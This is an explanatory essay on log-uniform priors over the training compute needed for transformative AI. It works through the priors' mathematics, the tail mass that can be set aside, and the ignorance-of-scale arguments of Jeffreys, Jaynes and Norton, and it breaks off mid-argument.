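# Log-uniform priors over the training compute needed for transformative AI

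## Training compute and the question the prior answers

A log-uniform prior over training compute expresses uncertainty about how much computation it would take to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the world. It assigns the same probability to every tenfold increase in computation within a chosen range. To estimate the probability that such a system becomes possible by a given year, forecasters combine this prior with a projection of how fast training runs will grow. The method needs few inputs, but critics object that these inputs are arbitrary and determine the answer in advance.

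### Counting computation

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* describes one such operation as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP, an amount of computation, is easily confused with FLOPS or FLOP/s, which means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or data centre. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP.

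Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train one AI system. A large language model contains up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. During training, the model receives part of a sentence, and a procedure adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next word a little better. This process repeats over trillions of words. Adjusting one parameter takes a few simple operations each time, and the total depends roughly on the size of the model and the amount of data, both of which are enormous.

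Training compute, by convention, covers only the final training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its earlier model GPT-4.5, yet probably spent more on developing GPT-5 once the preparatory experiments are included. A forecast about training compute therefore leaves out these experiments, and a developer who can afford one sufficiently large run may still be unable to afford the experiments needed to learn how to do it.

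Training compute totals are so large that people in this field compare them by order of magnitude, or factor of ten. Training GPT-2 took about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 about 2.1 × 10^25, a difference of almost four orders of magnitude. A factor of three is about half an order of magnitude.

### What the forecasts are about

Much of this debate draws on two reports from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative system by comparison with the human brain, the genome and evolution. Cotra combined several such hypotheses and arrived at a median date of about 2050. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson set aside the details of how AI works and reasoned from the effort researchers had put in since 1956 without success. Davidson's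 central estimate was about an 8 percent chance of success by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave between 1 and 18 percent.

Cotra's report forecasts transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Davidson's forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as one or more computer programs that can "perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human", for no more money than a human would cost. A program that matched every human expert at a thousand times the wage would therefore not qualify as AGI.

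Transformative AI and AGI could each arrive without the other. A system that far surpassed people at scientific research but was poor at many other tasks might transform the economy without being AGI. Laws or slow adoption could also limit the effects of a system that fully met Davidson's definition of AGI. The probability of one is therefore only a rough guide to the probability of the other.

### How a compute forecast works

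A forecast from compute requirements has three steps. The forecaster first writes down a probability distribution over the compute requirement, the unknown amount of training compute that would suffice for transformative AI. They then project the compute available for the largest training run in each future year by multiplying the number of FLOP a dollar buys by the number of dollars somebody is willing to spend on one run. Finally, they find the probability, for each year, that the available compute is at least as large as the requirement.

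Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent probability that transformative AI requires 10^29 FLOP or less, and projects that the largest training run of some future year will use 10^29. The probability that an adequate run is possible by that year is then 30 percent. If the projection rises to 10^30, that probability rises by the amount the distribution places between 10^29 and 10^30, which might be five percentage points or twenty-five. A near-term forecast therefore depends mostly on the shape of the distribution over the next few orders of magnitude. Probability placed far above any affordable run affects the forecast only by leaving less probability for lower requirements.

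The result is the probability that somebody could carry out a large enough training run, which is not quite the probability that transformative AI exists. Data or suitable training environments may run short, and a large enough system may still be unreliable, but researchers may also find a method that needs less compute. Cotra's judgment that these considerations roughly cancel is a guess, though a forecaster has to make some guess here.

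Barnett (2025), who catalogued 36 innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, reports that better algorithms have greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Forecasters therefore distinguish physical compute, the number of operations the hardware performs, from effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. For example, if the reference year were 2020 and today's algorithms needed a tenth as many operations for the same result, a run of 10^27 physical FLOP would amount to 10^28 effective FLOP.

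A forecaster can also count the same algorithmic gain as a reduction in the compute requirement. If a system would have required 10^30 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, it now requires 10^29. Either method works, but using both counts the progress twice. Forecasters therefore need to specify which algorithms a compute requirement assumes.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Cotra had a measurement from image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years for transformative AI, reasoning that image recognition researchers were working directly on reducing that compute. Over ten years, a 16-month halving time gives a gain of about 180-fold, while a halving time of two and a half years gives 16-fold.

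### Why the requirement is the hardest part

The second and third steps are at least tied to measurable quantities. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold roughly every 17 months. How long this growth can last is debatable, but the starting point is reasonably well known.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training run with a published estimate is now probably that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts it at almost 10^27 FLOP, more than fifty million times the figure for GPT-1 in 2018. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) takes the same number from a *New York Times* article of October 2026, so both sources are likely giving the same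 estimate. It is an outside estimate, since the large companies do not publish the details of their training.

Epoch AI's own summary gives a lower figure for the record, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's model Grok 4. The two figures differ by a factor of two. Epoch AI considers the best-documented entries in its database accurate only to within a factor of three, and the most speculative to within a factor of thirty, so it is hard to be sure which run was larger. The difference hardly matters here, because a factor of two is less than a third of an order of magnitude.

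Two proposed estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI differ by 17 orders of magnitude, roughly the ratio of three billion years to one second. The lower estimate, about 10^24 FLOP, is based on the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood. The higher, about 10^41 FLOP, is based on the computation done by all nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to modern humans, since developers might have to repeat something like evolution's search. Training compute grew by about three and a half orders of magnitude from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, and it would have to grow by another 14 to reach the higher estimate.

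The obvious way to narrow such a range would be to count the operations used to train a system that had succeeded. Until recently, it was clear that nobody had trained one, but some people in the industry now dispute that. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, calls Astra AGI and had already declared AGI achieved in March. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was more cautious.

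These are personal judgements, and "AGI" has no agreed definition. If Astra did meet Davidson's definition, AGI would require at most about 10^27 FLOP with the algorithms of 2026, and a prior that reaches up to 10^41 would be of only historical interest. Transformative AI is defined differently, by an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. The only remaining evidence about its compute requirement is that training runs of up to about 10^27 FLOP have not yet had such an effect. The effect would take time to show, so a sufficient run might go unrecognised for a while.

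### A prior for the requirement

When direct evidence is this thin, a forecaster may begin with a prior, a probability distribution held before considering the evidence in question. The forecaster chooses which evidence to set aside at this stage. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the conventional start of AI research, and has since received only yearly reports on the inputs to the research and whether it has succeeded. Davidson then asks what probability that person should give to success by 2036. The forecaster can then update this probability on further evidence, such as how capable current systems are.

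A prior that looks neutral can imply strong predictions. Davidson begins with Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for predicting an event from past successes and failures. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and treats every value of that chance between zero and one as equally likely. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that, with each year as one trial, applying the rule in 1956 would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Davidson considers the 50 percent figure far too high, and sets the first-year chance by looking at how long other ambitious technologies took.

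The estimate also depends on the scale used to count trials. Davidson tries several definitions of a trial, including a calendar year and a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system. Counting in years gives a central estimate of 4 percent for the probability of AGI by 2036, while counting in compute gives 15 percent, largely because Davidson expected compute to grow quickly, which would fit many more trials into the same period. Under the compute definition, a step from 100 to 101 units counts as one trial, and so does a step from a million to 1,010,000, because both are 1 percent increases.

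The log-uniform prior places the training compute needed for transformative AI between a lower and an upper bound, and gives each order of magnitude between them equal probability. With bounds at 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, each of the 17 orders of magnitude receives just under 6 percent. A requirement between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP is then as likely as one between 10^39 and 10^40, although the second interval is a trillion times as wide. A forecaster may first set aside some probability for the case that no amount of compute within the range is enough.

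The log-uniform prior is a definite claim about a quantity of which almost nothing is known, so both its shape and its range need justification. It assigns the same probability to every tenfold increase in compute within its range, though some amounts might seem far more plausible than others. The range runs from roughly the computation of one human life to that of all animal evolution, and moving either end would change the probability assigned to each order of magnitude.

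## What an even spread over orders of magnitude means

Giving each order of magnitude the same probability means using a uniform distribution over the logarithm of the compute requirement. The base-10 logarithm of a power of ten is its exponent, so with bounds at 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, every exponent between 24 and 41 is equally likely.

### Density, median and mean

Let T be the compute requirement, L the lower bound and U the upper bound. The probability that an amount t would suffice is the share of the range, in orders of magnitude, that lies below t:

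P(T ≤ t) = log(t/L) / log(U/L)

With base-10 logarithms, the numerator is the number of orders of magnitude from 10^24 to t, and the denominator is 17 for the bounds above. The probability that 10^30 FLOP would suffice is therefore 6/17, or about 35 percent. Each additional order of magnitude adds 1/17, or about 5.9 percentage points.

The density, which is the probability per FLOP in the neighbourhood of t, is

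f(t) = 1 / (t ln(U/L))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The density is highest at the lower bound and falls in inverse proportion to t, so at 10^24 FLOP it is 10^17 times as high as at 10^41. However, each order of magnitude is also ten times as wide as the one below it, and the greater width exactly offsets the lower density. SciPy's *Log-Uniform Distribution*, a page of documentation for a scientific software library, describes 0.1, 1 and 10 as "all equally likely" when the range runs from 0.1 to 10. Taken literally, this is wrong, since the density at 0.1 is a hundred times the density at 10. It is true of intervals whose ends have the same ratio, such as 0.1 to 0.2 and 5 to 10.

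The median, the amount of compute with a 50 percent chance of being enough, is at the midpoint of the range of exponents, 10^32.5 or about 3 × 10^32 FLOP. The exponent 32.5 is no more likely than any other in the range, so the median is not a best guess in the usual sense. The middle half of the probability covers eight and a half orders of magnitude, from 10^28.25 to 10^36.75 FLOP.

*Log Uniform Law*, part of the documentation for the statistics package Uranie, gives the mean as (U − L) / ln(U/L). Here the mean is about 2.6 × 10^39 FLOP, eight million times the median, and there is a 91 percent chance that the requirement is below the mean.

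The mean and median are so far apart because the size of the largest values affects the mean but not the median. Suppose a repair is equally likely to cost $1, $1,000 or $1 million. The median cost is $1,000, but the mean is about $334,000, nearly all of it due to the most expensive case. Similarly, requirements between 10^40 and 10^41 FLOP have only 5.9 percent of the log-uniform prior's probability but contribute 90 percent of its mean. The mean is therefore of little use for forecasting, because it depends almost entirely on requirements far beyond any foreseeable training run.

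### The same range, spread evenly over FLOP

A forecaster might spread the probability evenly over FLOP rather than over orders of magnitude, so that P(T ≤ t) = (t − L) / (U − L). Nine-tenths of the range from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP lies above 10^40, so the last order of magnitude receives 90 percent of the probability and the last two receive 99 percent. The probability that 10^30 FLOP would suffice falls from 35 percent under the log-uniform prior to one in a hundred billion.

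Almost nobody would accept this as a statement of ignorance. Someone who held it would be 99 percent sure that transformative AI requires more than 10^39 FLOP, about a trillion times the compute of the largest training runs so far. Such a strong opinion would need strong evidence. Davidson similarly counts trials as percentage increases because absolute increases would not reflect his deep uncertainty about the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI requires.

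The log-uniform prior looks just as lopsided on a linear scale of FLOP. It puts 88 percent of the probability on the lowest 1 percent of the range, up to 10^39 FLOP. No distribution over this range can be even in both FLOP and orders of magnitude, so anyone who wants an even spread has to choose one scale and justify the choice.

### How failure changes the probabilities

Suppose that developers have tried every amount of compute up to x and none has sufficed. The forecaster can now rule out all requirements up to x. To find the probability that a larger amount y would suffice, they divide the probability between x and y by all the probability above x:

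P(T ≤ y | T > x) = [log(y/x) / log(U/L)] ÷ [log(U/x) / log(U/L)] = log(y/x) / log(U/x)

The vertical bar means "given that". The term log(U/L) cancels, so the result doesn't depend on the lower bound L. If y is ten times x, the numerator is 1 in base-10 logarithms, and the probability is one divided by the number of orders of magnitude between x and U. This probability is the conditional chance per order of magnitude.

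| Largest amount that has failed | Orders of magnitude remaining | Chance that the next tenfold increase suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 17 | 5.9% |
| 10^30 FLOP | 11 | 9.1% |
| 10^35 FLOP | 6 | 16.7% |
| 10^40 FLOP | 1 | 100% |

When a training run fails to produce transformative AI, the forecaster lowers the probability that any given larger amount of compute would suffice, but raises the probability that the next tenfold increase would. If runs of up to 10^27 FLOP have failed, the probability that 10^30 FLOP would suffice drops from 35 percent to 3/14, or about 21 percent. The probability that the next tenfold increase would suffice rises to 1/14, or about 7.1 percent, because the same total probability is now spread over only the 14 remaining orders of magnitude.

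This rising chance is different from the constant 5.9 percent that the prior gives each order of magnitude at the outset, though the two are easy to confuse. In a problem from MIT OpenCourseWare, a car dealer says that the lifetimes of a certain kind of car are uniform between 0 and 150,000 miles. If so, a new car has a one-in-three chance of dying in each stretch of 50,000 miles. A car that has survived the first stretch has a one-in-two chance of dying in the second, and a car that has survived two will certainly die in the third. The dealer confuses these chances when he concludes that the car he is selling, which has run for 50,000 miles, is as likely to die in the next 50,000 as it was in the first.

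Statisticians call the corresponding rate the hazard function. William & Mary's notes on the uniform distribution define it as the density divided by the probability of surviving that long. For a uniform distribution that ends at b, it is 1/(b − x), which grows without limit as x approaches b. In the log-uniform prior, b is the exponent of the upper bound, and x is the exponent of the largest amount of compute that has failed.

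### Whether the rise makes sense

Each time a step fails, a forecaster with a log-uniform prior thus becomes more confident that the next one will succeed. Davidson points out this property when he considers a log-uniform model as an alternative to his own framework, in which each failure lowers the chance of success on the next trial. He thinks the log-uniform model suits someone who believes AGI is very likely to arrive by the time developers use as much compute as evolution did.

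His reason is that his own framework works poorly with an upper bound. Suppose a forecaster knows that AGI needs more than 10^20 FLOP and is 90 percent confident that it needs no more than 10^40. If each failure lowers the chance of success on the next trial, most of that 90 percent has to fall early in the range. Davidson calculates that such a forecaster would have to assign a probability of more than 50 percent to success by 10^23 FLOP, only three orders of magnitude into a range of twenty. Spreading the same 90 percent evenly over the range would make that probability about 14 percent.

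Yet Davidson rejects a normal distribution over the time until AGI because of similar behaviour. Far enough into its tail, each further year of failure makes success in the next year more likely. He considers this unreasonable because someone who had watched 500 years of sustained effort fail should not grow steadily more confident about the coming year. The same objection applies to a log-uniform prior unless there is a good reason to expect success by the upper bound. Davidson accepts this condition and warns that if the end-point of a uniform distribution is arbitrary, the chance of success per trial is arbitrary too.

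What to conclude from a failed search depends on the reason for the bound. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) discusses a case in which Sherlock Holmes deduces that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. If his deduction is sound, each empty bust raises the chance that the next one contains the pearl, and if the first five are empty, the last is certain to contain it. A less confident detective would begin to wonder, after several empty busts, whether there was a pearl at all.

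Forecasters of transformative AI have much more reason for doubt than Holmes. If 10^40 FLOP had failed, a forecaster who followed the formula would be certain that the next tenfold increase would succeed. Most people would suspect that the argument for the upper bound was wrong, perhaps because AI needed something that more computation could not supply. The problem is much milder near the lower bound, where six failed orders of magnitude raise the chance that the next one succeeds only from 5.9 to 9.1 percent. The rise is therefore a small part of the forecast for the next few tenfold increases, and the formula is hardest to defend at amounts of compute that nobody is close to using.

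### Setting probability aside

A forecaster can allow for a mistaken upper bound by setting aside some probability, called tail mass, for requirements above U or for the case that no amount of compute suffices. If the tail mass is q, the prior spreads the remaining 1 − q evenly over the range. For any t up to U,

P(T ≤ t) = (1 − q) log(t/L) / log(U/L)

After failures up to x, the probability that y would suffice is

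P(T ≤ y | T > x) = (1 − q) log(y/x) / [(1 − q) log(U/x) + q log(U/L)]

for any y up to U. The extra term in the denominator is the tail mass, which failures within the range can never rule out.

Falk and colleagues work through the same mathematics with a missing letter. There is an 80 percent chance that the letter is in a desk with eight equally likely drawers, so each drawer starts with a 10 percent chance of holding it. After one empty drawer, the chance that the letter is in the next one is 11 percent, and after seven it is 33 percent. The chance that the letter is in the desk at all falls from 80 percent to 78 percent after one empty drawer and to 33 percent after seven. They call the first probability, which rises with each empty drawer, the short-term hope function, and the second, which falls, the long-term hope function.

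We can treat the 20 percent chance that the letter is elsewhere as two extra drawers that nobody can open. The searcher's chance of finding the letter in the next drawer is then one divided by the number of unopened drawers, including those two. Similarly, a 20 percent tail mass for the compute requirement is equivalent to 4.25 extra orders of magnitude above 10^41. The chance that the next tenfold increase suffices is then one divided by the sum of 4.25 and the number of orders of magnitude remaining up to 10^41.

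| Largest amount that has failed | Chance that the next tenfold increase suffices, with 20% tail mass | Probability that nothing up to 10^41 FLOP suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 4.7% | 20% |
| 10^30 FLOP | 6.6% | 28% |
| 10^35 FLOP | 9.8% | 41% |
| 10^40 FLOP | 19% | 81% |

With this tail mass, a forecaster who saw that 10^40 FLOP was not enough would give the last step a 19 percent chance of success and would mostly conclude that the upper bound was wrong. This is much more reasonable than being certain that the last step would succeed.

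Davidson's own log-uniform model puts 20 percent of the probability in a tail and spreads the other 80 percent evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP, so each receives 4 percent. The lower bound is what he calls brain debugging compute, the computation needed to run a brain-sized system for two weeks. By 2020, training runs had covered about 2.7 of the 20 orders of magnitude without producing AGI, which Davidson calculates raises the probability for each remaining one to about 4.5 percent.

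The same failures barely change the tail mass. When Davidson gives a 20 percent prior probability to AGI being impossible, the log-uniform model raises it to only 22 percent by 2020, because so little of the range had been tried without success. In a version of his main framework that counts compute from 1956 and has a high initial chance of success, the same 20 percent rises to 50 percent. So how much a forecaster learns from past failures depends heavily on where they start counting.

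Tail mass also helps answer a question from an online forum thread, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*. The questioner expects the probability of an AI takeoff within the next ten years to rise as technology advances, and asks whether continued failure should at some point lower it. One reply connects the question to the hope function. Suppose ten years of growth always adds four orders of magnitude of compute. With a tail mass of 20 percent, the chance of success within the next ten years rises from 19 percent at 10^24 FLOP to 48 percent at 10^37, where four orders of magnitude remain. It then falls as less of the range remains, returning to 19 percent at 10^40. Without tail mass, it would reach 100 percent at 10^37 and stay there.

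Forecasters have to choose the size of the tail mass by judgement, and the choice matters most near the upper bound. With 1 percent of the probability in the tail, the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute is enough is 5.8 percent at 10^24 FLOP and 85 percent at 10^40. With 50 percent in the tail, it is 2.9 percent at 10^24 and 5.6 percent at 10^40. The chance still rises after every failure within the range, so a forecaster who thinks it should fall needs a different distribution.

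## The argument from ignorance about scale

One defence of an even spread over orders of magnitude is that it suits somebody who has no idea how large the compute requirement is. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows even the rough size of the requirement.
2. A prior that expresses this ignorance should not depend on the unit of measurement.
3. The only density that stays the same when the unit changes is proportional to 1/t, where t is the amount of compute.
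4. A density proportional to 1/t gives every order of magnitude the same probability.

The last two steps are mathematically correct. The dispute is about whether forecasters are this ignorant, and whether their ignorance determines a unique probability distribution.

### From ignorance to a formula

This reasoning is much older than AI forecasting. In *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys (1939) looked for a formal way to express ignorance of a quantity's value. For a quantity that could lie anywhere between zero and infinity, he proposed a uniform distribution over its logarithm.

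His main reason was that the same unknown often has several equally good descriptions. A physicist can describe a substance by its density or by its specific volume, which is one divided by the density. Some methods of measuring an electron's charge give the charge, and others give its square. A prior that is uniform in density is not uniform in specific volume, so the answer would depend on which description the physicist chose. A log-uniform prior avoids this problem because raising a quantity to a power only multiplies its logarithm by a constant, so a prior that is uniform in the logarithm of density is also uniform in the logarithm of specific volume.

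Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, derived the same rule from the principle that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. He imagined two observers estimating the rate of a random process with watches that run at different speeds. They will get different numbers for the rate. But if neither has any idea of the time scale, Jaynes argued, they have the same information and should start from the same prior.

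The derivation for compute is short. Suppose one forecaster counts in FLOP and another in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Whatever number t the first forecaster uses for an amount of compute, the second uses kt, where k is the conversion factor. Call their densities p and g. A narrow interval of width dt in FLOP has width k dt in the other unit, and the two forecasters must give it the same probability:

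p(t) dt = g(kt) k dt

If they are equally ignorant, p and g are the same function, so

p(t) = k p(kt)

This has to hold for every positive k, since the choice of petaflop/s-days as the unit is arbitrary. Setting t = 1 gives p(k) = p(1)/k, so the density is inversely proportional to the amount of compute. The probability that the requirement lies between two amounts a and b is then proportional to ln(b/a), which depends only on their ratio.

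This property, called scale invariance, means that multiplying the quantity by a constant leaves the distribution unchanged. The 1 percent increases in compute that Davidson counts as trials also don't depend on the choice of unit, since a 1 percent increase in FLOP is also a 1 percent increase in petaflop/s-days.

### Changing the unit and knowing nothing

A forecast should not depend on whether compute is measured in FLOP or petaflop/s-days, but any prior can meet this condition. A forecaster who thinks the requirement is probably close to 10^30 FLOP can convert the figure to about 1.2 × 10^10 petaflop/s-days without changing the probability that any particular training run would suffice. Jaynes himself points out that the ordinary rules of probability guarantee this kind of invariance.

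The derivation requires a much stronger assumption, that both forecasters apply the same probability function to their numbers even though their units differ. If the first forecaster gives some probability to the range from 10^30 to 10^31 FLOP, the second has to give the same probability to the range from 10^30 to 10^31 petaflop/s-days, which is roughly 10^50 to 10^51 FLOP. Only somebody who had no idea whether the requirement was closer to 10^30 or 10^50 FLOP could accept that. The second premise, which looks like a harmless point about units, therefore depends on the first premise, that nobody knows anything about the size of the requirement.

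Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, criticises Jaynes at this step. If one observer measures a time in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the first will get a number one-sixtieth as large, so they are not in exactly the same state of knowledge. Norton grants that ignoring this difference is plausible, but he thinks a symmetry argument should rest on descriptions that really are symmetric.

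Forecasters of transformative AI also know quite a lot about how much compute it requires. Nobody thinks 10^5 operations, which a pocket calculator can perform, are enough to train such a system. The record of failed training runs and the rough estimates from brains and evolution narrow the range further. The first premise is false if it means complete ignorance, but it is more believable if it means that, within some wide range, nothing favours one order of magnitude over another. Facts about units cannot establish this, because it is a judgement about the evidence.

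Jeffreys's version of the argument also fits FLOP awkwardly, because he limited it to magnitudes with physical dimensions, such as lengths, and excluded pure numbers. Unlike a length, a count of operations has a natural unit, the single operation. Counting conventions vary, since a multiplication followed by an addition can count as one operation or two, but this changes the total by a factor of two, which is far too little to make 10^30 and 10^50 interchangeable.

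### Why the prior needs bounds

The density 1/t gives the same weight to each of infinitely many orders of magnitude, so its total is infinite. Statisticians call such a prior improper, but they often use one anyway because observations can turn it into a distribution whose total is one.

Without bounds, the 1/t density gives no probability that 10^30 FLOP would suffice, because the probability below 10^30 and the probability above it are both infinite and their ratio is undefined. Jeffreys saw this as an advantage, since somebody who knows nothing about a quantity should have no opinion on whether it is above or below a given value. But it is a serious problem for a forecaster, and failed training runs don't solve it. If every amount up to 10^27 FLOP has failed, the probability between 10^27 and 10^30 is finite while the probability above 10^30 is still infinite, so the chance that 10^30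 suffices comes out as zero.

Jeffreys considered a similar complaint, that his rule gives zero probability to any finite interval. He replied that if a quantity could have any value in an infinite range, finding it in an arbitrarily chosen interval would be a remarkable coincidence. If earlier information suggested the interval, the quantity was not completely unknown, and the prior should have taken that information into account. AI forecasters have such information. They ask about 10^30 FLOP because developers may soon be able to afford it, and they think it might be enough because they already have some idea of what intelligence requires.

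In most laboratory problems, the exact bounds on the prior hardly matter. Jeffreys notes that the choice of a measuring instrument already implies rough limits on the size of the errors, and that cutting the prior off at those limits makes almost no difference if the observed spread is well inside them. The compute requirement is different because nobody has an observation from the middle of the range. The only data are failures at the low end, which remove the need for a lower bound, but a statistician must still choose an upper one.

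After a forecaster adds bounds L and U, the equation p(t) = k p(kt) still holds whenever t and kt are both between them. If L is below 10^25 FLOP and U is between 10^36 and 10^45 FLOP, moving an interval from 10^25–10^26 to 10^35–10^36 leaves its probability unchanged, but moving it to 10^45–10^46 reduces its probability to zero. The bounded prior also has a definite median, which is the kind of opinion Jeffreys thought an ignorant person should not have.

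Jaynes treats complete ignorance of scale as an idealisation, like a point in geometry. He admits that a problem does not stay equivalent when its scale changes from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy, but maintains that the reasoning holds over whatever range a person is actually ignorant about. He recommends starting with the 1/t density and adding information by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond that information. If the only information is that the compute requirement lies between L and U, the result is the log-uniform prior.

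I think this is the best version of the argument, because it openly treats the bounds as known and only the position between them as unknown. It also shows that the argument assumes a lot, since the forecaster has to know where the range ends but have no evidence about where in it the requirement lies. Any such evidence would be a further constraint and usually change the shape of the prior.

### Other descriptions of the same unknown

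The principle of indifference says that equal ignorance calls for equal probability. It has a long history of giving different answers to the same question. The nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's second endpoint is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is equally likely to have any value up to the radius, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle.

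Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, describes the problem as ill-posed in a technical sense. Jaynes thought it had a solution. He argued that because the problem does not specify exactly where the circle is, the answer should stay the same if the circle moves slightly, and only one distribution meets this condition. So a symmetry can sometimes settle which description to use.

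The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory is closer to the problem of compute. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and therefore volumes of up to 8 cubic centimetres. The probability that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less is 1/2 under a uniform prior over side length, but 1/8 under a uniform prior over volume.

A log-uniform prior avoids this conflict, though it needs a lower bound above zero. If a cube's sides can range from 0.5 to 2 cm, its volume can range from 1/8 to 8 cubic centimetres. One centimetre is halfway between the ends on a logarithmic scale of length, and one cubic centimetre is halfway on a logarithmic scale of volume, so the probability that the sides are shorter than 1 cm is 1/2 whether the prior is over length or volume.

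The same is true of any two descriptions of compute related by a power law. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of parameters in a well-designed model grows as the square root of its training compute. The 17 orders of magnitude of compute then correspond to 8.5 orders of magnitude of parameters. An even spread over parameters on this log scale gives a probability of 11.8 percent to each tenfold increase in parameters, and the log-uniform prior over compute gives the same probability to the corresponding hundredfold increase in compute.

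The log-uniform prior also does well in an example that Norton considers especially hard for the principle of indifference. A glass contains wine and water, and the ratio of water to wine is somewhere between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, so the two descriptions are symmetric. An even spread over the first ratio gives a 1/3 chance that there is more wine than water, and an even spread over the second gives 2/3. The log-uniform prior gives 1/2 in both cases. However, Norton notes that many other distributions have the same symmetry, so the example does not prove that the log-uniform prior is correct.

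Some natural descriptions of AI progress are not related to compute by a power law. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls as training compute rises. Part of the loss may be irreducible, because even a perfect model could not predict every next word. A forecaster might assume that transformative AI arrives when the loss falls below some unknown threshold, and spread the probability evenly over possible thresholds.

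Suppose the irreducible part of the loss is 1.7, a run of 10^24 FLOP reaches a loss of 2.0, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30 percent of the remaining gap. The loss is then about 1.80 at 10^27 FLOP, 1.74 at 10^30 and 1.70 at 10^41. These numbers are made up to illustrate how the improvements shrink as compute grows.

| What the forecaster spreads probability evenly over | Chance that 10^30 FLOP suffices | Same chance after failures up to 10^27 FLOP |
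|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of compute | 35% | 21% |
| Logarithm of the number of parameters | 35% | 21% |
| Loss | 88% | 66% |
| Logarithm of the loss | 88% | 65% |
| Logarithm of the gap between the loss and 1.7 | 35% | 21% |

Spreading probability evenly over loss puts much more of it on the first few tenfold increases in compute than the log-uniform prior does, because those increases produce most of the possible improvement. The first tenfold increase receives 30 percent of the probability and the last about 0.1 percent. Using the logarithm of the loss barely changes this, because the loss varies little over the range. Only an even spread over the logarithm of the gap between the loss and its irreducible minimum matches the log-uniform prior, because that gap is a power law in compute.

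Ignorance alone therefore does not justify using logarithms, since a forecaster could apply the same rule to loss, which is also positive. Jaynes warns that being positive does not by itself justify the 1/t rule. The quantity must also set the scale of a problem whose scale is unknown. Loss does not meet this condition because its known floor of 1.7 already gives it a scale.

A defender of the log-uniform prior could object that an even spread over loss is unreasonable, because a tiny reduction in loss near its floor might greatly change what a model can do. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how AI works, so a defender who relies on it is no longer arguing from ignorance.

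Using a uniform prior over benchmark scores creates a different kind of disagreement with the log-uniform prior over compute. Suppose models trained with 10^26 FLOP score 10 percent on some test and models trained with 10^30 FLOP score 90 percent. A forecaster who thought every score was equally likely to be the one required for transformative AI would put 80 percent of the probability on those four orders of magnitude, compared with 24 percent under the log-uniform prior.

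A forecaster could also place a prior on the number of ideas that researchers still lack. If ten times as much compute could make up for each missing idea, a uniform prior over the number of missing ideas would again give a log-uniform prior over compute. If compute cannot replace some of the ideas, the number of missing ideas does not correspond to any number of FLOP.

### Looking for a neutral description

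Jeffreys later found a more general rule that gives consistent answers under every change of variable. The rule, set out in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (Jeffreys, 1946), starts from the probability of the observations given each value of the unknown, which must vary smoothly with the unknown. In the simplest model of compute requirements, a training run's probability of success jumps from zero to one as its compute passes the requirement, so the rule does not apply.

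Norton argues that invariance cannot pick out a neutral prior, because sufficiently deep ignorance leads to too many invariances. His example is a quantity known only to be between 0 and 1. We can apply it to compute by letting u be the position of the requirement's exponent in the range, with u = 0 at 10^24 FLOP and u = 1 at 10^41 FLOP.

Norton redescribes the unknown in two ways. The first measures it from the other end, which replaces u with 1 − u, and the second replaces u with 1 − √(2u − u²). Both new quantities still run from 0 to 1, and applying either change twice gives back u. Norton therefore thinks an ignorant person should have the same distribution after either change.

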